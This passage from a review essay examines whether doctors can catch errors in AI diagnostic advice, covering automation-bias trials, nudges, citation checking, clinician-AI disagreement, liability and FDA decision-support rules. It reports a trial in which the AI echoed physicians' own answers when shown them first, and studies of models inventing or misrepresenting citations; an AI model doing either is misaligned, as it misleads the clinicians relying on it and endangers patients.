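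The two differences are nearly the same size, so on these figures the doctors moved towards a suggestion about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. They were not catching errors in any useful sense, and they benefited from the assistant because it was right more often than it was wrong. The numbers are small, so a larger trial might find that doctors can tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The comparison also does not fully answer Zwaan and colleagues, because it still has no group that got its wrong suggestions from a person.

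The doctors did benefit overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. For the first diagnosis alone, the improvement was 9.2 percentage points and not statistically significant. One of the study's affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The comparison also favored the assistant, because the doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up.

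Cusacovich and colleagues report that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest. The assistant may distract doctors who already know the answer. However, the researchers measured difficulty by how well the unassisted doctors did on the same cases, so cases on which those doctors were lucky counted as easy. The assisted doctors, with only average luck, would do worse on those cases even if the assistant did not distract them. The researchers rightly treat this result as needing another test.

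### Explanations and warnings

In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether image-based explanations helped clinicians when AI models were deliberately biased. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations, it was 63.9%, which was still below their baseline, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues wrote that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

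Written explanations have not done better since. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Experienced doctors might do better because they have more medical knowledge to test an explanation against. Still, the result supports Lim and colleagues' worry that a fluent argument can make a bad decision sound right.

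These results are a problem for anyone who defends the Explanation View by claiming that explanations expose errors. They do not affect Holm's argument that a doctor needs reasons to share with the patient.

A warning is simpler than an explanation because it only shows the doctor where to look harder. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in a second trial, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also received a two-part "nudge". The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second showed an accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three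 language models from different families. The physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is encouraging, though the interval is also consistent with a very small benefit. The results don't show that the nudge recovered about half of the 14 points from the first trial, because the two trials used different models and the second had no group with error-free advice. The two parts of the nudge were also tested together, so it is unclear which one worked.

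The light probably accounted for most of the effect, since nothing else showed physicians which recommendations to doubt. But the physicians were then relying on three AI systems to check a fourth, which helps only if the three do not share its mistakes. Automated checkers also make many mistakes of their own. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), one model checked another's answers against European cardiology guidelines, and researchers then checked the results by hand. Only about half of the claims the checker flagged were real hallucinations, and a single run caught about four in ten of the real ones. A doctor using a checker like that would waste time on false alarms and might be less careful whenever the light was green.

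### Who should give an opinion first?

Better-designed collaboration may help more than warnings. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and that physicians with access did worse than GPT-4 did alone. Because the model was usually right, the physicians must have ignored or rejected good advice, or failed to get it out of the model, rather than accepted too much wrong advice.

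Some of the same researchers then tried to fix the problem. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The physician and the system each analysed the case, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. One group saw the system's analysis before giving their own. The other group worked with ordinary resources first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then revised or kept their answers. Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes based on real patients.

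Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 85% when they saw the AI system's analysis before answering, and 82% when they saw it after giving a first answer. Everett and colleagues took the 75% from the first answers of this last group, so part of its improvement could come from taking a second look at the case. This does not apply to the group that saw the analysis before answering.

The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than the others. But a doctor who simply copied a good model would also score well. The trial had no planted errors, so it could not show how the same doctors would have done with a bad model.

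The doctors who answered first provide better evidence about checking, because the study recorded their answers both before and after they saw the AI advice. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12, and stayed the same in most of the others. Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four. The advice therefore did some harm, but much more good. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what went wrong in those 12 cases, and the scores don't show whether a lost point meant an unnecessary blood test or a missed cancer.

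The arrangement also had a weakness that affected the AI system more than the doctors. The system was supposed to ignore the doctor's answers and form its own view, but its answers matched the doctor's more often when the doctor had answered first. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the system's list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the system had. A doctor who answers first feels reassured when the system agrees, although it may partly be repeating what the doctor typed. The obvious remedy is to send the system only the case and withhold the doctor's answers until it has replied.

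One participant did catch an error when the system wrote that a patient had a fever. The doctor pointed out that this was not in the vignette, and the system agreed at once. The patient felt feverish but had a temperature of 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. Comparing the output with the record was a good check, but it was easy because the record was a page long and already open.

Even with the new design, the doctors did not beat the AI system working alone, which scored 87% in the main results and 90% in the abstract. This is a common finding. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. It also reports that highly trained experts are the most prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. A hospital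 that only warns its doctors against trusting AI could make this worse. But the comparison with AI alone covers only average scores on diagnostic tasks. A doctor who lowers the average slightly might still catch the few errors that would do the most damage, which an average score would not show.

### Three steps for checking a cited answer

A vignette has a known answer, but in practice a doctor who doubts a language model's answer has to check it against something else, usually the sources it cites. Ashoo divides this work into three steps, each of which takes more effort than the one before. The doctor checks whether the sources exist and contain the information claimed, then whether the model has interpreted them correctly, and finally whether the conclusion follows from them and suits the patient.

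A doctor can usually check whether a cited source exists in under a minute by following the link or searching for the title. This check is necessary because, in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, returned some citations to articles that do not exist. A program can do most of this checking, and a tool that searches a real database before it answers is less likely to invent sources.

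Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source. *Med-V1* (2026) used a small language model to judge this support. It distinguished invented citations from "content hallucinations", where the cited article exists but does not even partly support the claim. When GPT-5 cited articles by DOI (an article's permanent online identifier), its rate of content hallucination was 47.5%, while GPT-4o's was above 80%. But GPT-5 made 18.6 to 36.3 cited claims per answer, depending on the citation style, compared with 5.1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o, so a doctor would have several times as many claims to check.

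Suppose a doctor needs half a minute to confirm that a source exists and five minutes to find and read the relevant passage (both figures are invented). For an answer with 20 cited claims, the first step takes ten minutes and the second takes an hour and 40 minutes. That estimate may be realistic. Clinical Trials Arena reports a study in which a well-trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written summary, though a researcher labelling errors has to be more thorough than a doctor looking for serious ones. Doctors who read a source may also disagree about whether it supports a claim. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) asked physicians whether sources supported hundreds of statements, and an adapted version of GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

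A doctor with less time can check a few references and use them as a guide to the rest. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* gives some idea of how good a guide they are. GPT-5 answered 159 of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly. The researchers checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and for 44 of the right ones, and found invented or misrepresented references in 22 of the wrong answers and 7 of the right ones. Before any check, an answer has a 22% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to about 47% if the doctor finds a bad reference and falls to about 14% if the references are good. A bad reference is therefore a reason to distrust an answer, although slightly more than half of such answers are still right, and good references don't guarantee that an answer is right.

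Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, found an even larger gap between correct answers and supported ones. They gave three OpenAI models the reports of 97 randomised trials and asked them to judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning how likely flaws in its design or reporting were to distort its result. The models answered a standard set of questions, such as whether the researchers had concealed who would get which treatment, and explained each answer. A search program then picked the five passages from the report that best matched each answer and explanation, and GPT-5 judged whether these passages supported the answer, contradicted it or did neither.

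Ignoring differences of degree, GPT-5's overall judgements always agreed with those of human reviewers, but the passages supported only about 63% of those judgements. Across all the questions, the models' rates of support were between 60% and 65%.

Many of the judgements in this study were right but lacked visible support. Ashoo discusses it under a heading about nearly the opposite problem, wrong answers whose citations are all correct. Missing support does not always mean that the model made something up. The rate of support rose when the judge saw five passages instead of one, so some of the evidence was probably in parts of the report that the judge never saw. One permitted answer was "no information", which is hard to back with a quotation even when it is correct. The judge was also one of the models under test. The study is therefore weak evidence that a third of what these models write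 about trials is false. It is better evidence that a checker cannot tell from a model's agreement with experts whether its stated grounds are real, which a doctor needs to know before repeating them to a patient.

**Does the conclusion follow?** In the atrial fibrillation case, a language model might accurately describe two real studies, a trial in which the anticoagulant prevents most strokes and a study in which people with cancer bleed more, and conclude that this woman, who has cancer, should take the drug. To check that conclusion, the doctor has to work out whether the trial applies to her and then weigh strokes against bleeds by the patient's values, which the studies don't contain. That is most of the work of making the recommendation, and Ashoo asks why anyone would then use AI. One reason is that it can suggest something the doctor would never have thought of but can check, which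 may be how the assistant in Madrid helped with difficult cases.

Ashoo knows of relatively little research on how well physicians do at the third step, noticing a faulty synthesis when each citation is accurate. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a study of 142 trainee general practitioners, does treat this problem as a separate category. It distinguishes wrong answers with correct explanations from wrong answers whose explanations contradict the facts and from right answers with flawed explanations. Wrong answers with correct explanations are the most worrying for a doctor who checks only the sources, because every source will pass that check.

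### What vignettes leave out

None of these experiments measured what happened to patients. Everett and colleagues point out that a vignette already contains the history, the examination and the test results, while in practice a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. If the doctor never asks about a symptom, neither the doctor nor the AI system can consider it. Language models may also have an unfair advantage with vignettes, since their training data include many similar texts. The simulated consultations in Madrid were closer to practice because the doctors had to ask the questions themselves, but they could not order scans or laboratory tests.

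Errors are also much more common in these experiments than in at least some clinical uses. Qazi and colleagues planted them in half the cases. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found a hallucination rate of 1.47% in clinical notes written by AI. Writing notes is an easier task than diagnosis, so the rates are not directly comparable, but how often errors appear affects how carefully people check. A doctor who has signed off hundreds of good notes has less reason to read the next one carefully than a trial participant who has just found a mistake. The doctor may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the trials suggest, although there would also be fewer errors to miss.

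Time pressure also makes careful checking less likely. Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues expect it to compound the errors from automation bias, according to AuntMinnieEurope, which quotes their editorial on the study by Jabbour and colleagues. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, with no other patients waiting.

Other features of practice work in the doctor's favour. A real patient can object that the summary is wrong, a nurse or pharmacist may question the prescription, and a blood test the next morning may contradict the diagnosis. Doctors who use the same tool for months can also learn where it tends to fail, which nobody can learn from six cases in an hour. (Over the same months, they might lose some of the skill they need for checking, which these trials could not detect either.)

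A hospital could find out more by using the Madrid design. It would run the tool for every patient but show its suggestions in only a random half of consultations, then compare the diagnoses with the results of later tests and follow-up. To see who changed their mind, it would also need doctors to record a first opinion before seeing the suggestion. This takes time, but without that record the hospital can't tell a doctor who checked the advice and agreed from one who accepted it unchecked.

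## Who decides, and who answers for it, when clinician and AI disagree?

A patient has a CT scan. The physician reads it as normal, but an AI system flags an abnormality. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, use this case to introduce three proposals from the literature: the physician could defer to the system, overrule it, or bring in another physician. (By "disagreement" they mean only that the output differs from what the clinician would do, since a system need not believe anything.)

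To see the drawbacks of each proposal, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 scans show a real abnormality. (All figures here are invented.) The system flags 95% of the abnormal scans and wrongly flags 8% of the normal ones. The physician finds 80% of the abnormalities and wrongly reports one in 10% of the normal scans, so the system is better at both tasks. If their mistakes are unrelated, the system will flag about 78 scans that the physician considers normal, and only about 10 of those will show a real abnormality.

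| Response to the 78 flags | Real abnormalities found | False alarms acted on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept every flag | 10 | 68 |
| Keep the physician's reading | 0 | 0 |
| Let an equally skilled colleague decide | 8 | 7 |

### Deferring to the more accurate party

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that if AI systems come to outperform clinicians at tasks like diagnosis, doctors will be obliged to defer to them. Medical AI is meant largely to reduce human error, and it can't do that if doctors keep preferring their own intuitions. But Hatherley worries that patients who now trust a person would instead depend on something that has no goodwill towards them and that nobody can sensibly blame.

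Such an obligation rests on the track-record argument, which Lange (2025) sets out and then rejects in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. According to this argument, if a source is reliably right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its answers. Mixing in your own reasons can only pull you away from the better source, so the system's output should replace those reasons, not add to them.

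Hatherley cites Grote and Berens (2020) in support of the obligation, but the passage that Pozzi and colleagues quote from them is milder. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. They think it is hard to say how much weight the output deserves when nobody knows how the algorithm produced it. They write that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice" because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

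The track-record argument fails in the CT example. The system is better than the physician at both tasks, yet when it flags a scan that the physician read as normal, it is wrong about seven times out of eight. This is partly because abnormalities are rare. Only 38% of the system's flags are right before the physician's reading is taken into account, and a "normal" reading lowers that to 12%. Anyone who simply adopted the system's answer would ignore what the physician's reading adds. The argument holds only if the less accurate party has nothing to add, which may be true of a patient who knows no medicine but is rarely true of a radiologist.

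That doesn't justify ignoring the flags. Accepting all 78 is better than ignoring them if a missed abnormality is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, as it may well be for a possible cancer. But how much worse it is is a value judgement, like weighing a bleed against a stroke, and cannot be decided from the system's accuracy.

On Lange's own view, an output from a system with a proven advantage is a strong reason that doctors should weigh along with their others. They should defer by default, but hold back in any of four situations:

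- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees.
- The doctor has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

This list is sensible, but under its third item, a specialist who is about as good as the system never has to defer to it, and the list includes no guidance on what to do instead. Lange thinks few current systems would qualify for default deference anyway. Narrow imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

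### Can an AI system be an authority in medicine?

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, object on principle to clinicians deferring to AI. They start from Popowicz's view that doctors have epistemic authority because they have mastered a good method of inquiry. Medicine's method is to form hypotheses, test them against evidence and look for causes. Machine learning finds correlations in large amounts of data without needing a theory to explain them. They argue that a system that works so differently cannot have the authority that medicine's method confers, so it should remain a tool, however accurate it is.

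London's example of lithium, which doctors prescribed for years without knowing how it worked, challenges this argument. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine tries to close such gaps, for instance with randomised trials, rather than simply accepting them. Accepting something merely because it works may be practical, but in their view that gives no reason to think it true.

This reply is weaker than it looks. Trials can test an AI tool just as they test lithium, so the method that gives medicine its authority can also support particular uses of AI. Doctors don't always reason from causes either. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that experienced clinicians recognise patterns before they think about mechanisms. The reply is more convincing against a system that has only matched old records, like the network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk.

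An institution may decide to defer to an AI system before any doctor is involved. Kerasidou and Kerasidou mention that NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, has approved a skin cancer detection system that can also work autonomously. If a hospital uses the system that way, it defers on behalf of all its doctors, because no clinician forms an opinion that could differ from the output.

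### When each side has different evidence

The question about the CT scan has a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet, but treatment decisions are often less clear. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old with sudden shortness of breath, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease, whose scan shows a small clot in a minor branch of the lung arteries. A hypothetical AI system that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, prefers close monitoring without treatment. A clot in the lung can be fatal if untreated, but for clots this small the evidence is mixed and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

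The system can compare this patient with many earlier ones. Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, and has heard that they are afraid of bleeding after a bad experience with anticoagulants. The two may therefore disagree about the evidence, how much weight it deserves, or which harm is more important to avoid. Each kind of disagreement needs a different response. A doctor can look for missing evidence or repeat a test, but has to ask the patient whether a bleed would be worse than a larger clot.

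Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might choose a short course of anticoagulant, which would give the system's output some weight without following it completely. This could be the right choice, but a compromise is not necessarily safer than either original plan. If the clot needs no treatment, a short course adds a risk of bleeding for no benefit. Dr Parker should choose it only if the output is a reason to think the clot is more dangerous than it seemed.

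Dr Parker also has a simpler reason to doubt the recommendation, which Pozzi and colleagues don't discuss. They imagine the system comparing the patient with others who are stable and generally healthy, but this patient has kidney disease and has bled before. If the comparison works like that, Dr Parker can reject the recommendation because it is based on the wrong group of patients.

The paper concludes that medicine should not have a standard protocol for every kind of disagreement. That is a fair warning against crude rules, but a junior doctor on a night shift still needs to know whom to call and who decides in the meantime.

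### Calling a colleague

Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose that if an AI diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge, another physician must give a second opinion. They argue that two physicians can explain their beliefs to each other and share responsibility for the decision, which a physician and an AI system cannot do. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports a similar argument that doctors learn to explain their reasoning to one another, which can expose errors and blind spots on both sides.

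The rule does well in the CT example, where the colleague finds 8 of the 10 abnormalities and acts on only 7 of the 68 false alarms. But these numbers hold only if the two physicians make unrelated mistakes. A scan that one radiologist misreads is probably harder than average, so a real colleague would find fewer than 8. It would help if the colleague read the scan before hearing the first physician's opinion.

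Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time, which a patient with a clot in the lung may not have. This objection would be decisive if the patient were collapsing. It is less persuasive for Dr Parker's patient, who is stable and whom Dr Parker wants to monitor anyway, because a phone call takes a few minutes. They also worry that the second physician might recommend a third treatment, and then nobody would know how to choose among the three. That can happen, but the two physicians can at least discuss why they differ.

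A more serious problem is that the rule applies only to disagreements, so it treats agreement as safe. Pozzi and colleagues use Rosenbacke and colleagues' term "false confirmation" for cases where the clinician and the system agree but are both wrong. In the CT example, both miss a real abnormality in only about one of every 2,000 scans, but this would happen five times as often if the physician missed everything the system missed. The second-opinion rule would catch none of these cases. To find them, a hospital would have to ask a colleague to read a random sample of the scans on which the physician and the system agreed.

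Language models have weakened part of Kempt and Nagel's argument, because a physician can now ask a system for its reasons and argue with the reply. This is still a poor substitute for talking to a colleague. The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer, and the system may partly repeat what the physician has told it, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues. It also can't share the responsibility.

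### Overruling with reasons

According to Pozzi and colleagues, the World Health Organization, the American Medical Association and the EU's AI Act all support letting clinicians override an AI system. None of the passages Pozzi and colleagues quote specifies when a clinician should do so.

Requiring clinicians to overrule any output they cannot verify would discard findings in the cases where a system that can detect abnormalities physicians miss is most useful. In the CT case, a physician who looked at the scan again and still saw nothing would dismiss the flag, and some of the 10 real abnormalities would be missed.

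Pozzi and colleagues could not point to documented cases of patients harmed because someone wrongly overruled a medical AI system, and they say that researchers have largely neglected the question. They cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, in which five people were seriously injured after someone overruled a computerised safety system. The crash shows that overruling can be dangerous, but it doesn't show how often patients are harmed this way in hospitals.

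Funer and Wiesing (2024) propose a better rule in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*. They argue that physicians have professional freedom only because it helps them serve their patients. Unlike a patient, who may refuse treatment for no good reason, a physician may not make recommendations arbitrarily. So if studies show that a tool leads to better decisions for patients in a given situation, the physician has no right to ignore it. The physician may still depart from the tool's recommendation, and sometimes must, if there are reasons to think it is not best for this patient. A bleed last month that is missing from the record would clearly be such a reason, but a dislike of computers would not.

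The difficult cases are those where an experienced doctor senses something is wrong but can't say what. Bjerring and Busch, who favour deference, think such know-how can sometimes excuse a doctor who departs from the AI's output. Pozzi and colleagues object that calling it an excuse treats clinical experience as second-rate. Neither side can settle this by argument alone, because some doctors' hunches are better than others'. A hospital could record hunches before the outcomes are known and count how many prove right.

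*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (2024) argues that clinicians should help shape AI tools rather than passively receive their output. With support from their institutions, they can feed their judgements back into a tool's design, for example by telling developers how accurate it needs to be for a particular task. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, the article also argues that patients should be "fellow workers" who help interpret the output. Dr Parker's patient would then contribute evidence about the earlier treatment as well as a preference about the next one.

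Feedback mainly helps future patients, and it can mislead. If a physician dismisses an AI flag and orders no further tests, nobody finds out whether the abnormality was real unless the patient comes back ill. A log of such decisions would therefore make overruling the AI look safer than it is. To correct for this, the hospital would need to follow up at least some of the patients whose flags physicians dismissed.

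### What clinicians say they need to understand

For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (2024), Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England for an average of 52 minutes each. During labour, these clinicians use cardiotocography, which records the baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions, to help decide whether to intervene. The researchers described OxSys, an AI-based version still in development that drew on data from 60,000 births, and asked what the clinicians would want to know before relying on it. They then looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

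Accuracy mattered most to the clinicians. They cared a great deal about how the tool had been built and tested, and didn't much care whether a university or a company had built it. They wanted to know which patients the research had included, how well the tool detected a baby who was short of oxygen, how large its margins of error were and when it didn't work. These details are close to the institutional explanations that Theunissen and Browning recommend. The clinicians also wanted to judge the evidence themselves. They expected to remain responsible, and one obstetrician said that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay.'"

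None of these clinicians used the tool in the study, so the interviews show only what they thought they would do. The study was also part of the project to develop OxSys, and the researchers found some participants through existing contacts. Dlugatch and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well people without AI expertise can evaluate such systems.

*Clinicians' roles and necessary levels of understanding* (Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues, 2024) reports less agreement among 15 medical students in Germany. The students were in their fourth or fifth year and had worked full-time in hospitals for at least five months. In video interviews in the summer of 2021, they discussed two hypothetical tools, one to guide surgeons during abdominal operations and one to predict the course of chronic kidney disease. All wanted proof that a tool benefits patients, but beyond that the researchers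 identified two lines of argument.

They call the first "the one relying". On this view, a clinician should use whatever causes the least harm on average. The clinician needs to know the tool's benefits and risks, and that a competent body has reviewed the evidence, but does not need to know how the tool works. If a patient is harmed, the clinician is not accountable as long as the evidence supported using the tool and the patient had been told about the risks. One student said that following the tool would still have been "the most rational thing to do" even after a bad outcome.

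According to "The one controlling", the clinician should check each recommendation against the individual patient. That requires basic knowledge of machine learning, the data behind the tool and its limits, and how the tool reached the recommendation. Some students added that the clinician should have enough experience to manage without the tool. A clinician who trusts the tool blindly is at fault if it is wrong.

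These are types of argument, and the study can't show how many students hold each. Five of the seven passages quoted for "the one relying" come from a single student, and the paper quotes another student in support of both types. Funer and colleagues describe a continuum. The difference could still matter in a hospital. Faced with the flagged CT scan, one doctor might order further tests because the system has a good record, while another might first want to know what it had detected. A hospital that hires both will need a common rule.

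### Who answers for the outcome?

If the clinician who relied on a well-tested tool is not accountable, it is unclear who is. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues (2025), in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, use two traditional conditions for moral responsibility to explain this problem. People are responsible for an outcome only if they understood well enough what they were doing and had control over it. A responsibility gap arises when something goes wrong and nobody meets both conditions. The standard example is an opaque system that acts on its own, because no human controls it and the system is not a moral agent.

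Ammeling and colleagues argue that this gap can arise in medicine in a less obvious form, even though a physician normally makes the final decision. A physician who can't interpret an output may not be able to recognise that it is faulty, which weakens the knowledge condition. The physician's control is also limited, because the error may have entered the system years earlier, when someone collected the training data. So many people have contributed to the system that each of them can blame the others.

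The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors in the United States, said in April 2024 that the physician is ultimately responsible. This means patients know whom to hold to account, and physicians have a reason to look again before they make a decision. But a second look helps only with things the physician can see. In the CT case, the physician can re-examine the scan but not the training data, and holding the physician responsible for both will not improve the data. Lawton and colleagues called clinicians in this kind of arrangement "liability sinks".

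Physicians may also face liability both for following a wrong recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool, as *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) warns, citing work by Chew and colleagues. The two risks may not be equal. In the CT example, a physician who dismisses all 78 flags misses about 10 abnormalities, and each time the record will show that the system had flagged the scan. A physician who accepts every flag sends 68 people for unnecessary tests, and few of them are likely to sue. Fear of litigation would then push physicians towards accepting flags, whether or not that was best for patients. Some clinicians in Dlugatch and colleagues' study said that this fear contributes to their profession's caution.

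Aiersilan proposes treating the physician and the AI system as a single unit that is responsible for the diagnosis. The system would analyse the patient's data, and the physician would have access to the same data and have to justify accepting or overruling the result. The proposal is appealing partly because the law now separates a doctor's negligence, a hospital's responsibility for its staff and a manufacturer's responsibility for a defective product. An error that arises from the interaction between a doctor and a system may not fit neatly into any of these categories.

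The main problem is that the unit has no money or licence to lose, so if it misdiagnoses someone, a court still has to decide how much the physician, the hospital and the developer should each pay. Aiersilan also leaves formal moral responsibility with the physician, so his proposal could change very little. He suggests that hospitals protect clinicians who override a flawed recommendation, but a physician often learns only later whether the recommendation was flawed. Physicians most need protection when they had good reasons to override a recommendation that turned out to be right.

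The requirement to give reasons is more promising. If physicians record why they accepted or rejected an output, a later reviewer can judge the decision by what the physician knew at the time. Writing down reasons takes time, which is why Aiersilan wants insurers to pay for it. Physicians may also paste in the same sentence every time.

Ammeling and colleagues recommend assigning responsibilities in advance. Before installing the CT system, for example, a hospital could agree with its physicians that they must look again at every flagged scan and record their reasons. The hospital could agree to have a colleague available and to follow up dismissed flags, while the developer would be responsible for the training data and the published error rates. (Provider groups want developers to take on more of this accountability.) If a missed abnormality then harmed a patient, an investigator could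 check whether anyone had failed to do their part. But patients can be harmed even when everyone has done what they agreed to do. In the CT example, about 2 of the 10 real abnormalities get past the colleague as well. Those patients could not get compensation from any scheme that requires someone to be at fault.

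## When does the law count on the clinician to do the checking?

In the United States, developers can sell some clinical decision support software without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, provided that clinicians can check the software's recommendations for themselves. In these cases, the law relies on the clinician instead of a regulator. In the European Union, most AI medical devices need an assessment by an outside body before sale, and the EU's AI Act will also require competent people to oversee them in use, so the law there relies on the clinician in addition to other checks.

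### The four American criteria

Congress created the American exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which took certain software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for developers and the agency's own staff, explains how the agency interprets the exception. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

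1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as entries in a patient's record, clinical studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
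4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

A system that flags abnormalities on CT scans is a device because it analyses images, even though a radiologist can look at the same scan. Software that advises patients is also a device, because its users are not professionals.

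The stroke tool for atrial fibrillation could count as a device or not, depending on the data it uses. FDA's examples include software that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a heart monitor report and ranks the treatment options, which meets the criterion on recommendations. Software that detects the condition from the heart trace is a device. If the developer improved the stroke tool by having it calculate, from a recording, how much of the time the patient's heart spends in fibrillation, the tool would become a device. If a cardiologist's report already gave that figure, the tool could probably read it from the record and stay outside the definition. A developer who wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to leave out some useful data.

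### What the professional should be able to see

FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information to meet the criterion on independent review:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the data it needs, with instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and how good they have to be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies;
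- for each patient, the relevant facts and gaps, such as missing or unexpected values.

The guidance is not binding, and developers may find another way to make review possible. But FDA does not excuse software because it is complex or proprietary. It also warns against overloading professionals with information and advises developers to put what matters most to the decision first.

Much of this is what Theunissen and Browning call an institutional explanation. The FDA also wants something closer to an ordinary explanation. In one of its examples, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, based partly on the radiologist's report. The developer trained the tool on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and publishes a summary of its performance. The FDA still classes it as a device, because the professional cannot tell which information the tool used, whether the development and validation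 data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

Good test results alone therefore do not qualify software for the exception, so the exception is close to the Explanation View. Opaque software can still reach doctors as a device if it meets FDA's requirements for safety and effectiveness. This is sensible in principle, because the regulator handles the cases that the clinician cannot check.

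FDA's list includes much less about values. It does not include a statement of how the software weighs one harm against another, though a good description of the method might cover this. One of FDA's examples, a tool that drafts treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment, does use the patient's preferences as an input. But a doctor could receive everything on the list and still not know that the stroke tool treats a bleed as 0.75 times as bad as a stroke.

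### Two ranked lists

The FDA describes two tools that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments according to a patient's diagnosis and demographics. One ranks chemotherapy drugs, and the other ranks treatments for depression.

| What the professional gets | Cancer tool | Depression tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to review, and a clear list of inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
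| The studies that best match this patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings and contraindications | Yes | No |
| Legal status | Not a device | Device |

An oncologist who doubts the top-ranked drug can open the most relevant study and may find that it excluded patients over 75. A psychiatrist using the other tool has only the ranking, like the doctor in Holm's breast cancer example.

The table doesn't cover whether the rankings are good. The developer of the depression tool could make it qualify for the exception by adding the missing material, without changing any rankings. The cancer tool's status also doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the reports. If a ranking draws on 30 studies and an oncologist needs five minutes to read each one (both figures are invented), reading them all would take two and a half hours. Reading the three closest matches would take 15 minutes, so pointing to those three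 probably helps the oncologist check the ranking more than supplying all 30.

### Urgent decisions

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion on independent review because the professional is unlikely to have time for one. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA regulates it. A sepsis alarm is a device for a similar reason.

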